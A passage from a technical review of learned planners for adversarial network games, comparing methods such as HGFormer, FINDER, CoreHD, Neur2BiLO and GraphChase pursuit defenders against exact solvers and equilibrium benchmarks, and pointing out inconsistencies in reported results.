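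Removing the information about distances and numbers of edges lowered the score from 289 to 279. This is odd, because units don't move at this stage and the edges don't affect the payoff. Blue's layout may have depended on the graph, or the larger network may have been easier to train.

### Can the payoffs be right?

The reported payoffs don't fit the stated game. Lv and Lei write that each node's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The total value of 70 nodes is then at most 70, and about 35 on average, so Red couldn't score the reported 289.

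A second problem is that Blue's actual layouts were probably different from the ones described. If Blue placed its units in proportion to the nodes' values, as described, every node would offer Red the same value per unit. With half of Blue's budget, Red could then capture at most half of the total value, or about 17.5 on 70 nodes. Even a crude method would fall short of this by less than the value of one node, or about 6%, but the greedy heuristic's reported shortfall is 16%.

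The scores still show which method did better, provided all methods faced the same graphs and layouts, but not what share of the network Red captured.

If Blue did place its units in proportion to value, that was a strong opening, because no visible layout could hold Red to much less than half of the total value in the first stage. Red can capture about half, give or take one node, by starting with the nodes that have the most value per Blue unit. Any weakness in Blue's play would therefore have to come later.

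### Moving units and feeding the results back

Once play begins, a second policy moves Red's units. For every node where Red has units, it scores the neighbouring nodes and sends a share of the units to each. The policy combines the transformer's encoding of the whole graph with the output of a smaller network that processes only a node's immediate neighbours. Its reward rises when Red gains valuable nodes or more units relative to Blue, and falls with the cost of moving.

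Lv and Lei train the two policies in three phases:

1. The placement policy trains alone, with a reward for the value it captures immediately.
2. The movement policy trains with PPO, starting from the layouts that the placement policy produces.
3. The placement policy trains again. Its reward is now the value it captures immediately plus half of what Red earns in the rest of the game.

The third phase can help when, for example, Red has resources for only one of two nodes. The first is worth 1.0 and has no useful neighbours. The second is worth 0.9 but lies next to a weakly held node, and Red can expect to finish with 1.7 if it starts there. In the first phase, the policy ranks the first node higher. In the third, the first node scores 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5 and the second scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 1.75, so the policy ranks the second node higher.

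On 70 nodes, starting from HGFormer's own placements, the movement policy scored 389, beating a mixed-integer program that optimised one round at a time (362) and a simple rule (282). The program took more than 500 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for HGFormer. On ten nodes, the policy and the program scored almost the same, at 53.3 and 52.9.

This solver maximises the next round's payoff without accounting for where its units will be in the round after, whereas the policy was trained on whole games, so beating the solver is not the same as beating an exact solution. Because Blue follows a fixed rule, finding the best sequence of moves is in principle a one-player problem, and even a solver that looked two rounds ahead would be a harder test.

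Over the complete game on 70 nodes, the results were:

| Placement and movement | Score | Cost of moving | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy placement, rule-based movement | 275 | 152 | 13 seconds |
| Two learned policies, trained separately, from simpler networks | 329 | 102 | 0.12 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program at each stage | 359 | 88 | More than 550 seconds |
| HGFormer without feedback | 389 | 78 | 0.16 seconds |
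| HGFormer with feedback | 396 | 70 | 0.16 seconds |

Lv and Lei call the mixed-integer program an upper-bound reference, but HGFormer beat it by 10%, so it can't be an upper bound. They also write that feedback raised the score by more than 8% on graphs of 50 and 70 nodes, but the increases in their figures are about 2%, from 266 to 271 on 50 nodes and from 389 to 396 on 70. The largest increase was 4.6%, on 60 nodes. Feedback had a clearer effect on moving costs, which it reduced by about 11% on both 50 and 70 nodes.

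Lv and Lei also combined the solver's placements with the learned movement policy, which could have shown whether a better opening leads to a better result. But on 20 and 50 nodes, the reported scores and standard deviations are identical to those for learned placements with the round-by-round solver. Two different combinations are very unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures may come from a copying error.

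The larger limitation is that HGFormer never faced an opponent that adapts. Blue reinforces threatened or captured nodes according to a fixed rule, and Red trains and plays against that same rule. A Blue player who learned how Red moves could, for instance, leave a node open as bait, then attack the nodes Red had emptied to take it. Lv and Lei acknowledge this and plan to study adaptive opponents, hidden information and equilibrium strategies.

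### Opponents that fight back

*DiffNash* (2026) later dealt with parts of this problem. It trains policies that randomise over how to divide a budget among separate nodes, and evaluates them by their distance from equilibrium instead of their win rate. However, its game has no graph, and each side moves only once.

A planner for the online game Generals.io is more closely related to both 2025 systems. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to move armies between neighbouring squares of a grid of up to 23 by 23. Both players move at once, and each sees only its own squares and those around them. When armies meet, they cancel unit for unit, and the larger one keeps the remainder. A player wins by capturing the square where the opponent's general stands.

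The planner learned with PPO, entirely by playing against its current self. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first, this reward gave it almost nothing to learn from, because random moves rarely capture a distant general. Training therefore began with the two generals 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in five stages. The planner moved up a stage once it won 60% of its games against random play. An and Zhou reported a win rate of 64% to 80% against random play as one of their main results.

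For real games, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of the latest version. They suggest that the average keeps some skill against opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play. From early in training, the averaged version was stronger by 65 rating points on average, which means it would win about 59% of games against the latest version.

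The finished planner played on the game's public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, and won all 13 of its rated games against the strongest rule-based program.

These opponents are a much harder test than random moves or a fixed rule, because the planner had never trained against them and they could change their play between games. The first of the two top players had 256 games to look for a weakness and still won only about a quarter of them. But Straka and colleagues report no measure of exploitability, so an opponent trained specifically against the planner might do much better, as the one in Go did.

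## How close do learned planners come to exact solvers in interdiction?

Exact solvers can find the optimum on small interdiction problems, so researchers can measure how far a learned planner falls short of it. The gaps they report range from under 1% to almost 50%. Some of the smallest come from tests in which a learned attacker, rather than an optimal one, chose the attack.

### Predicting the whole plan at once

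*Network Interdiction Goes Neural* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) turns the mixed-integer program for shortest-path interdiction into a graph. The graph has a vertex for each yes-or-no decision x_ij, each distance π_i and each constraint. A line joins each constraint to every variable that appears in it, and is labelled with that variable's coefficient. In one of the paper's examples, the program for a network of 7 nodes and 12 edges becomes a graph of 32 vertices: 12 decisions, 7 distances and 13 constraints (one per edge, plus the budget).

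A *graph neural network* then passes information along these lines. In each round, every vertex combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, using functions learned in training. After the last round, the network gives each edge a probability of belonging to the best plan. With a budget of k edges, the simplest way to use this output is to interdict the k edges with the highest probabilities.

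This network learns to predict solutions from problems that a solver has already solved. It doesn't act as an agent against an opponent, make a sequence of moves or receive a reward. The opponent is represented only in the constraints and the solver's answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two problems, making the shortest path longer and making the maximum flow smaller:

| | 20 nodes | 30 nodes | 100 nodes |
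|---|---|---|---|
| Path length, as a share of the optimum | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| Reported optimality gap, shortest path | 18.25 | 19.75 | 23.25 |
| Remaining flow, as a share of the optimum | 122% | 128% | 133% |
| Reported optimality gap, maximum flow | 8.2 | 9.6 | 38.2 |

Judging by the reported ratios, the learned plans for maximum flow are about 20% to 30% worse than optimal, and they get worse as the networks grow. The reported gaps can't be percentages, because a flow 22% above the optimum is listed with a gap of 8.2. They may be in units of flow. The model beat two simpler graph neural networks in every test, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these predictions with a greedy heuristic, so it's hard to tell how much the model learned. The test networks also had an edge between every pair of nodes, unlike road or pipeline networks.

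If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve every interdiction problem exactly, but a learned planner could still come very close on typical ones. The claim that P ≠ NP clearly prevents learned methods from approximating exact solvers is therefore too strong.

Predicting each edge separately can also fail when several plans are equally good. Suppose a journey has two stages, each with two parallel roads, and the interdictor can delay two roads. Delaying both roads in either stage works equally well, but delaying one road in each stage achieves nothing. If half of the training solutions use the first stage and half use the second, the neural network should give all four roads a probability of 1/2, so picking the top two could select one from each stage. A planner that chooses one road at a time can avoid this by scoring the parallel road higher after its first choice.

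A solver can also repair such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared two searches by the solver SCIP on 200-node flow problems, one over all plans and one over only those close to the network's prediction. The restricted search began to find better plans than the full search after about 25 to 35 seconds. This is a more promising use of the network, although they conclude that it isn't yet a reliable solver.

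### Predicting the opponent's best result

A neural network can predict how well the opponent will do against any given plan, instead of predicting the plan itself. *Neur2BiLO* (Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for several problems, including *knapsack interdiction*, in which one side makes some items unavailable before the other solves a knapsack problem with the rest. The items could be nodes, some of which a defender protects before an attacker with a limited budget picks its targets.

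One method samples many plans, solves the opponent's problem exactly for each, and trains a neural network on the results. It then encodes the trained network in a mixed-integer program and uses a solver to search for the plan with the best predicted outcome. Finally, it solves the opponent's problem exactly for the chosen plan, so the reported result is exact for that plan, even if the plan isn't optimal.

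Dumouchelle and colleagues prove that in interdiction, the loss from using predictions is at most a constant that depends mainly on their accuracy. The basic argument is short. Let Φ(x) be the opponent's true best result against plan x, and N(x) the prediction. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x̂ is the plan with the lowest prediction and x* is the true optimum, then

Φ(x̂) ≤ N(x̂) + ε ≤ N(x*) + ε ≤ Φ(x*) + 2ε.

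The chosen plan is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound requires the network's prediction error to be at most ε for every plan the solver might choose, not just on average over the training data. Because the solver selects for low predictions, it tends to find plans whose danger the network underestimates.

*Graph4BiLO* (Elrefaei, Hua and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original network with a graph neural network. The earlier knapsack experiments trained a separate network for each problem size, while one graph network can handle them all. The graph network found plans about as good as those from Neur2BiLO on problems with 20 to 100 items, and a version trained only on 20 items also worked on 40 and 60. But the solver became much slower. A problem with n items gives a graph of 3n + 1 vertices (181 for 60 items), and the program needs extra yes-or-no variables for the calculations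 at each one.

### One node at a time, from the last stage back

*Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems* (Nabli and Carvalho, 2020) trains a planner that makes a sequence of choices. In its *multilevel critical node problem*, a defender vaccinates up to three nodes, an attacker infects up to three others, and the defender then protects up to three more. The infection spreads along edges to every node it can reach without passing through a vaccinated or protected one. The defender wants to save as many nodes as possible, and each side sees all earlier moves.

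The planner picks nodes one at a time, so to choose three out of 100 it compares 297 options instead of 161,700 possible sets. As with the fifteen sensors, picking one at a time can in principle still find the best set, because the opponent doesn't move between picks.

Training runs backwards from the end of the game:

1. The program plays random moves until only one choice is left. It tries every node for that choice, records the best result, and trains a neural network to predict it.
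2. It then stops with two choices left. For each possible next node, the network from the previous step estimates the final result. The program takes the highest estimate if the defender is choosing and the lowest if the attacker is, and trains on that figure.
3. It keeps adding one choice until it reaches the start of the game, up to nine choices from the end.

A good estimate of future value prevents greedy mistakes. In the earlier three-road example, the greedy heuristic starts with the last road, after which the best final length is only 4. Starting with a parallel road allows a final length of 12. A planner that compares estimates of these two lengths will start with a parallel road as long as each estimate is off by less than 4, because the lengths differ by 8.

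Larger errors can reverse it, and errors can build up in this method because each stage learns from the next stage's estimates. Another weakness is that the random opening moves, though they can produce any position that good play would reach, will usually produce positions that good players would avoid.

Nabli and Carvalho compared their planner with an exact solver and with a heuristic that chooses which nodes to vaccinate as if there were no protection stage, then solves the rest of the game exactly.

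| Nodes | Exact solver's time | Heuristic's gap and time | Learned planner's gap and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 s | 0.3%, 6 s | 0.5%, 0.4 s |
| 40 | 241 s | 7.6%, 13 s | 5.0%, 0.9 s |
| 60 | 405 s | 7.3%, 38 s | 4.4%, 1.5 s |
| 80 | 636 s | 3.8%, 60 s | 2.7%, 2.8 s |
| 100 | 848 s | 2.7%, 207 s | 49.6%, 8.7 s |

The learned planner was 185 times faster than the exact solver on average, but the solver's times come from an earlier paper and the planner ran on a GPU.

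The learned planner's gap is harder to interpret than the heuristic's because the planner made the choices for both sides. Its gap is the difference between the number of nodes saved in that game and the number saved under optimal play, so a poor defence against a poor attack could produce a gap of zero. The heuristic's vaccinations face the best possible attack, which avoids this problem. Nabli and Carvalho acknowledge that mistakes in the later stages can make a strategy look better or worse than it is.

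The jump in the average gap at 100 nodes is attributed to one outlier among 85 networks, without which the average falls to 17.8%. These averages imply that the outlier had a gap of about 2,700%, so learned play saved roughly 28 times as many nodes as optimal play. Since there were only 100 nodes to save, optimal play can have saved no more than three. The learned attacker therefore missed a devastating attack, and an operator who used this planner to check the network's safety would have been badly misled.

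A better test would fix the learned vaccinations and use the exact solver for the attack and protection, so that the difference from the optimum measures only the quality of the vaccinations.

*Network Interdiction Goes Neural* claims to present the first learning-based method for network interdiction, to its authors' knowledge. That is true only if "network interdiction" means problems such as shortest paths and maximum flows. Four years earlier, Nabli and Carvalho had trained a planner for an attack on a network, a problem they described as related to interdiction games. Dumouchelle and colleagues had published learned solutions to knapsack interdiction and a critical node game a few months before the paper.

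### Training an attacker alongside the defender

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Robust Coverage Network under Worst-case Facility Losses*, train two agents in turn. The defender chooses sites for facilities, such as emergency stations, one at a time. The attacker then removes some of them. The defender's score is the number of customers within reach of a facility before the attack plus the number within reach afterwards. Miao, Zhang and colleagues call this the first use of deep reinforcement learning on problems with a leader and a follower, but Nabli and Carvalho had used it on such problems six years earlier.

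The trained defender proposes up to 1,280 plans for each network. The trained attacker attacks each plan ten times, and the program keeps the plan with the best average score. These are the results for the better of two neural networks, next to the exact solver Gurobi and tabu search, which repeatedly improves a plan while avoiding recent changes:

| Nodes | Facilities built, removed | Gurobi's time | Tabu search's gap and time | Learned planner's gap and time |
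|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4, 1 | 0.08 s | 0.48%, 0.39 s | 0.44%, 0.03 s |
| 50 | 8, 3 | 125 s | 2.57%, 10 s | 1.27%, 0.07 s |
| 100 | 15, 5 | No plan in an hour | 2.75%, 152 s | 0.00%, 0.16 s |

The planner came close to the optimum on problems with 20 and 50 nodes, and with 50 nodes it was about 1,800 times faster than Gurobi. At that size, its gap to the optimum was 2.0% when counting only the customers still covered after the attack. The gap in the full score is smaller because half of that score does not depend on the attack.

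The 0.00% gap on 100 nodes is measured against the best plan Miao and colleagues had, which came from their own method, because Gurobi found none. It therefore doesn't show how close their method comes to the optimum. Gurobi's failure is also weak evidence that exact methods can't handle this problem, since any 15 sites make a valid plan. The program they gave Gurobi lists all 3,003 possible attacks in advance, with a separate variable for every customer under each attack. The decomposition methods described earlier add attacks only when they matter, and would have been a stronger comparison.

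A computer can check any one plan against all 3,003 attacks. Miao and colleagues instead judge the proposed plans with the trained attacker, because they consider exact solvers too slow for this. But an average over ten of its attacks can hide the worst one. A sensible compromise would be to shortlist plans with the trained attacker and then check each shortlisted plan against every attack.

### Breaking up a network

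*Network dismantling* is the problem of removing as few nodes as possible so that only small connected pieces remain. For example, an attacker might choose which routers to disable, or a health service might choose whom to vaccinate. The problem has only one player, since nobody responds to the removals, but it is still NP-hard. The optimum is usually unknown on large networks, so researchers can only compare methods with one another.

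The obvious heuristic is to remove nodes in order of *degree*, the number of edges they have. FINDER, a program from 2020, instead uses deep Q-learning to estimate the long-term benefit of removing each node. It was trained on random networks of 30 to 50 nodes, in which a few nodes had far more edges than the rest.

Its training score is the size of the largest connected piece after each removal, as a fraction of the original network, averaged over the removal of every node. In a line of five nodes, removing them from one end to the other leaves largest pieces of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 nodes, for a score of (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/25 = 0.40. Removing the middle node first and then its two neighbours gives 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.24. A planner therefore gets a lower, better score by breaking the network up early.

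FINDER did well in early tests. In a network of 62 people linked to the 9/11 attacks, removing the 16 with the highest degree left a connected group of 14, while FINDER removed 14 people and left a group of nine. On nine real networks, FINDER's average score was 0.089 (lower is better), compared with 0.092 for a heuristic that recalculates degrees after each removal. Its lead was much larger when some nodes cost more to remove than others, with scores between 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for the next best method.

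### How later tests changed the ranking

*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 methods on 185 real networks with up to 1.69 million nodes. The table shows the median share of nodes that each method had to remove before the largest piece held at most 10% of the network. Each median covers only the networks on which the method finished.

| Method | Learned? | Nodes removed | Networks completed |
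|---|---|---|---|
| CoreHD | No | 10.7% | 100% |
| Belief propagation (BPD) | No | 10.7% | 98.4% |
| Min-Sum | No | 10.9% | 96.8% |
| Stable-AGDM with reinsertion | Yes | 11.4% | 90.8% |
| MIND | Yes | 14.7% | 85.4% |
| FINDER | Yes | 15.3% | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated after each removal | No | 16.1% | 100% |
| Degree, calculated once | No | 20.0% | 100% |
| Random order | No | 77.3% | 100% |

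FINDER still beats both degree heuristics on this measure, but it removes over 40% more nodes than CoreHD. Newer learned methods haven't reliably closed this gap. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) introduced MIND, which removes slightly fewer nodes than FINDER but failed on about one network in seven. FINDER is the only learned method that finished all 185 networks.

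CoreHD first finds the network's *core*, the part where loops provide alternative routes, by repeatedly stripping away nodes with fewer than k neighbours, usually with k = 2, until every remaining node has at least k. It then removes the node with the highest degree in the core, recalculates the core and repeats. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) describes CoreHD as consistently competitive with more sophisticated methods, especially on networks with few edges.

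CoreHD also chooses one node at a time but does not estimate future value. Recalculating degrees after each removal lowers the share of nodes removed from 20.0% to 16.1%, and CoreHD lowers it to 10.7%. A well-chosen rule that responds to the current network can therefore achieve more than FINDER's learned look-ahead.

Some of the learned methods' success also comes from *reinsertion*, a step that involves no learning and puts back nodes whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. Adding it to Stable-AGDM cut the median from 19.5% to 11.4%, although that version finished fewer networks. FINDER might also have done better with reinsertion, but Yang and colleagues list no such version.

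The choice of measure only partly explains FINDER's fall. FINDER learned to keep the largest piece small throughout the removals, not to reach 10% with as few removals as possible. But on a measure of the largest piece's size up to the 10% point, it scored 0.092, slightly worse than recalculated degree at 0.089 and well behind the best-ranked method, Explosive Immunization, at 0.065. Bias against FINDER is unlikely, since one of its developers, Changjun Fan, also co-authored the benchmark.

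The benchmark treats all nodes as equally costly to remove, so it doesn't overturn FINDER's strongest early result. It also covers only single networks. If a power grid depends on a communications network, losing a node in one can disable nodes in the other. FINDER misses these links because it scores the nodes of each network separately. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) extends FINDER's approach to such systems.

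More computing time didn't help either. CoreHD and belief propagation had median running times below two seconds. LLM4CN, which uses a language model to search for programs that rank nodes, took a median of 4,676 seconds and finished only 55% of the networks.

### Networks larger than those in training

A graph neural network uses the same functions at every node, so it can run on a network of any size, though its choices may not remain good. FINDER was trained on networks of at most 50 nodes, yet it ran to completion on every large network in the tests by Yang and colleagues. They report that its results were weaker on smaller networks, while CoreHD and belief propagation stayed competitive at every size.

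Nabli and Carvalho trained their planner on networks of 20 to 60 nodes, so the last two rows of their table test it on larger ones. The gap stayed small on 80 nodes, and on 100 nodes it was 1.8% when edges were one-way and 4.1% when nodes had different values. But the disastrous outlier was also on 100 nodes, and an average over a few dozen networks can easily miss failures like that. The method also slows down as networks grow, because its first choice on a 100-node network requires evaluating 100 networks of 99 nodes.

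Miao and colleagues took planners trained on 100 nodes and applied them to real networks with up to 2,472. Between them, the two neural networks they trained found the best plan of any method tested in 19 of 21 cases, and neither took more than four seconds on any case. But the choice of neural network mattered a great deal. In a district of Beijing with 2,043 nodes, one scored 3,679 and the other 3,103, worse than simulated annealing at 3,451. On random networks of 400 and 500 nodes, considering 1,280 plans instead of 128 made the results slightly worse. Miao and colleagues suggest that the trained attacker misjudged plans on networks of unfamiliar size, so considering more plans gave the program more chances to pick one that only looked safe.

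Nobody knows the optimum for these larger networks, but solvers can often bound how far a plan is from it. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) revisits an interdiction model whose developers had compared their heuristic only with other heuristics and argued that exact methods fall short on large problems. A free solver found proven optima for the 18 smaller of the 36 test problems. It ran out of time on the other 18 but still produced good plans and a bound on the best possible result.

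## How close do learned planners come to equilibrium play?

In interdiction, one side reveals its plan and the other responds. When police pursue a fugitive on a road network, both sides move at once, and the fugitive usually can't see where the officers have gone. The police, as defender, may then need to randomise their moves. Their worst-case result is compared with the value of the game, which is the most a defender can guarantee. On small maps where researchers know this value, learned defenders have guaranteed between almost none and nearly all of it.

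### The pursuit game

*Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition of a network security game. The attacker is a fugitive who tries to reach an exit within a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. The defender controls several police officers. At each step, the fugitive and all the officers move simultaneously to neighbouring nodes. An officer catches the fugitive when both are on the same node. The defender gets 1 if the fugitive fails to escape within the horizon, and 0 otherwise.

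The officers know where the fugitive is throughout, for example from a GPS tracker, but the fugitive sees only the officers' starting positions. The fugitive (the attacker) therefore plans a fixed route, while the officers (the defender) need a policy that responds to the route so far. A policy's worst-case utility is its chance of stopping a fugitive who takes the best route against it.

As in An and Zhou's game, very few of the defender's possible moves are legal. In a 100-node network, there are 100⁴ = 100 million ways to assign each of four officers a next node, but if each officer has four neighbouring nodes, only 4⁴ = 256 are legal.

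### Five ways to train the officers

GraphChase, the benchmark by Zhuang and colleagues, compares five learning methods. NSG-NFSP, by Xue and colleagues, is a neural version of fictitious play. Each player has one network that learns a best response to the opponent and another that learns to imitate the average of those responses over time. This average strategy should approach equilibrium. The networks take the current state and one legal move as input and return a score for that move, instead of producing an output for each of the 100 million moves.

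Xue and colleagues also simplify the fugitive's choices by having the program select a whole route or an exit rather than one step at a time. A fugitive who learned step by step would spend many early games in dead ends, and the officers would be training against someone who hardly ever escaped. The program rates each choice by its average payoff in recent games, and sometimes picks one at random so that it doesn't reject a good choice after a few bad results.

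*NSGZero* (2022) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations of the game and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Three neural networks guide the search: a dynamics network, a value network and a prior network, which suggests moves to try. Control is decentralised, so the program can consider each officer's moves separately. With four officers who have four moves each, it considers 16 options instead of 256 combinations.

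*CFR-MIX* (2021) builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching separately in each situation that a player can distinguish. There are too many situations to store, so neural networks estimate the regrets.

The other two methods are versions of PSRO, which repeatedly trains a new best response to the opponent's current mixture. Pretrained PSRO first trains the officers on a set of practice tasks, so that later responses don't have to be trained from scratch. Grasper pretrains on many games with different starting conditions, such as the positions of the exits, and then fine-tunes the result for a particular game. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises Grasper for assuming that the fugitive always takes a shortest path to the chosen exit. A fugitive who takes a detour may easily exploit officers trained this way.

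### Two small games with known values

GraphChase includes small grids with four officers, four exits and a known value of either 0.5 or 1. Zhuang and colleagues explain the value of 0.5 using a 5 × 5 grid. Two of the exits are more than three steps away for the fugitive, but officers can reach them in exactly three, so a rational fugitive avoids both. Only one officer can reach either of the other two exits in time, and that officer can't cover both. The fugitive and the officer each choose one of the two at random, so they meet half the time. Similar reasoning gives a value of 0.5 for one of the 7 × 7 games.

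This is almost the same problem as guarding one of two equally valuable nodes, so an officer who always chooses the same exit has a worst case of zero.

On the 7 × 7 game with a value of 0.5, the five methods scored between 0.21 and 0.49. On the 7 × 7 game with a value of 1, they scored between 0.23 and almost 1. In both games, the best score was very close to the game's value and the worst was less than half of it.

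These are *pseudo worst-case* scores, taken over a limited selection of attacker plans, so apart from chance variation they are upper bounds on the true worst-case score. The defence that scored 0.21 on the game with value 0.5 therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.29. The one that scored 0.49 may be nearly unexploitable, or the selection may have left out the plans that exploit it.

The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because two tables in the GraphChase paper give different scores for the 7 × 7 game worth 1:

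| Method | Score in the first table | Score in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| NSGZero | 0.9997 | 0.741 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.637 | 0.982 |

Swapping the two scores in the second table would make it roughly agree with the first for this game, but not for the game worth 0.5. A third table agrees with the first. The paper also gives a horizon of four steps for the second table but seven in its list of training settings, so the tables may describe different experiments. Either way, they don't establish which of the two methods is better.

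### Testing every route

An earlier version of the paper used a stricter test. Zhuang and colleagues trained defences with a horizon of six steps on the 7 × 7 grid, then played each one against all of the fugitive's available routes up to a maximum length. The fugitive sees nothing after the start, so some fixed route is always a best response, and the test gives close to the exact worst case against fugitives who stay within the length limit and don't revisit nodes.

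NSGZero and CFR-MIX were so slow that the table shows their results on a 5 × 5 grid, where the routes had up to four or eight steps instead of six or twelve:

| Method | Grid | Value 0.5, short routes | Value 0.5, long routes | Value 1, short routes | Value 1, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 7 × 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Grasper | 7 × 7 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
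| NSG-NFSP | 7 × 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| NSGZero | 5 × 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CFR-MIX | 5 × 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Pretrained PSRO and Grasper did well when the game's value was 1 but failed when it was 0.5. One likely reason is that the second game requires the officers to randomise. If training made their choice between the two nearby exits predictable, their worst-case result would be close to zero, even if they moved sensibly otherwise.

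A simple rule would have beaten all of these defences on the 5 × 5 game whose value is 0.5. It sends one officer to each of the two distant exits, and the officer near the other two exits chooses between them by coin toss. This guarantees 0.5 if three different officers can fill these roles. Pretrained PSRO, Grasper and NSG-NFSP trained for two to eight hours on the larger grid and guaranteed no more than 0.12.

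The later scores of 0.21 to 0.49 are much better, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement is real, because both the training and the test may have changed. NSGZero's score on the 7 × 7 game with a value of 1 rose from 0.06 in the earlier version to 0.9997 in the later one.

### Does more time make the game harder?

Every defence in the table did as well or worse when the fugitive could take longer routes. The defences may have been fitted to short routes, or the game itself may have become harder for the officers.

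In general, a longer horizon can't raise the value of the game for the defender, because the fugitive can still use every shorter route. It can lower the value if it gives the fugitive time to reach an exit that was previously too far away. The original value is then the wrong benchmark, and a falling score doesn't necessarily mean the defence has got worse relative to the best possible one.

That doesn't seem to be the case on the small grids. In the 5 × 5 game with value 0.5, officers who follow the simple rule can stay at their exits once they arrive. A fugitive who takes a longer route will meet an officer at a distant exit and still has an even chance of meeting one at a nearby exit, so the value stays at 0.5 however long the game lasts. By the same argument, the other value stays at 1 if each officer can reach a different exit before the fugitive does.

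Zhuang and colleagues' table also gives the same true values for short and long routes, so the drop in CFR-MIX's score from 0.38 to 0.16 probably reflects a real weakness. Most of these methods assume during training that the fugitive takes short routes, so their officers get little practice against one who takes a long route.

### City streets

Scores on city maps look much better, although the true values are unknown. Zhuang and colleagues tested a map of Singapore with 372 nodes and one of Manhattan with 620. Both had ten exits and a horizon of 15 steps, with four officers in Singapore and six in Manhattan. These are approximate worst-case scores from 1,000 games:

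| Method | Singapore | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| NSG-NFSP | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| NSGZero | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.997 | Not tested |
| Grasper | 0.998 | Not tested |

Grasper's score in Singapore is close to the maximum of 100%, so it would be almost optimal if it were the exact worst-case score. But the attackers in the test may have missed Grasper's weaknesses, and the small grids show this can happen. The Manhattan score of 0.89 could be close to the best possible result or well below it.

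A high score is also weak evidence that the officers can randomise well. If they start close enough to the exits, the game may resemble the grid with a value of 1, where Grasper scored 0.97, rather than the one with a value of 0.5, where it scored 0.12.

Most of these tests assume that every road takes the same time to cross. Real roads differ in length and speed, which can change who reaches an exit first. If an officer is three roads from an exit and the fugitive is four, the officer arrives first when every road takes a minute. But if the officer's roads take two minutes each and the fugitive's still take one, the officer needs six minutes and the fugitive needs four.

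GraphChase can give each road its own travel time, so a player can end a step partway along a road and then continue or turn back. On a map of Mumbai with realistic travel times, the learned defender caught almost nobody.

The value of this game is unknown, so perhaps no defence could stop a well-trained fugitive very often. The two rule-based fugitives can be stopped, though, because the exit-guarding heuristic catches them every time. Learned defenders did far better on the version of the map where all roads take equally long, so those results are a poor guide to performance on real roads.

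### Too many routes to list

The programs got stuck listing escape routes on a 30 × 30 grid. A grid that size has about 30 quadrillion shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, compared with 924 on a 7 × 7 grid, and allowing detours adds more.

In the earlier version of the paper, Zhuang and colleagues tried a 100 × 100 grid with four officers, 12 exits and a horizon of 200 steps. After four days, NSG-NFSP and Grasper had produced nothing usable. NSGZero and Pretrained PSRO had completed some training, but their worst-case scores were still almost zero.

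*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every route by building each one node at a time. A neural network takes the route so far as input and outputs a probability for each possible next node. The probability of a complete route is the product of the probabilities of the nodes chosen, so a route whose three nodes were chosen with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 has a probability of 1/24. A similar network places the defender's officers on edges one at a time.

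In this simpler, one-shot game, the officers choose their edges before the fugitive sets off and don't move afterwards. The fugitive loses if the route crosses any of those edges.

TSO trains the planners without computing best responses. If a player uses every available plan in equilibrium, all the plans must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would switch to the better ones. TSO therefore samples plans for both sides and adjusts the neural networks to make plans with above-average payoffs more likely and the others less likely. A bonus for randomness keeps every plan in use, and TSO reduces this bonus as training goes on.

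TSO is also designed to avoid settling on a mediocre plan too early. It samples a plan, rules it out, then samples another and learns from the second one. In a test with 513 routes and 22,500 ways to place two officers, a version without this step got stuck further from equilibrium than the full version.

### How far PSRO ends up from equilibrium

Zhuang, Meng and colleagues measure the *duality gap*, which is the total amount the defender and attacker could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. In a zero-sum game, this is the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the earlier example with one guard and two nodes, suppose the defender always guards the richer node and the attacker always attacks it. The attacker could gain 1 by switching nodes and the defender could gain nothing by switching, so the gap is 1.

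The experiments compared TSO with PSRO and NAL, an existing method that uses the same kind of training but has to list every plan. The smallest game had 92 routes and 121 placements. The medium-sized games had up to 20,029 routes, still few enough to check every possible deviation.

PSRO ended much further from equilibrium than the other two methods in all of these games, with the same number of sampled games. TSO and NAL finished with similar gaps. NAL was slightly better in the smallest game, and TSO learned faster in the medium-sized ones.

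PSRO's result in the smallest game is especially notable because that game has 92 routes and 121 placements, so a linear program could solve it exactly. Zhuang, Meng and colleagues attribute the result to errors in PSRO's learned best responses, which accumulate from round to round.

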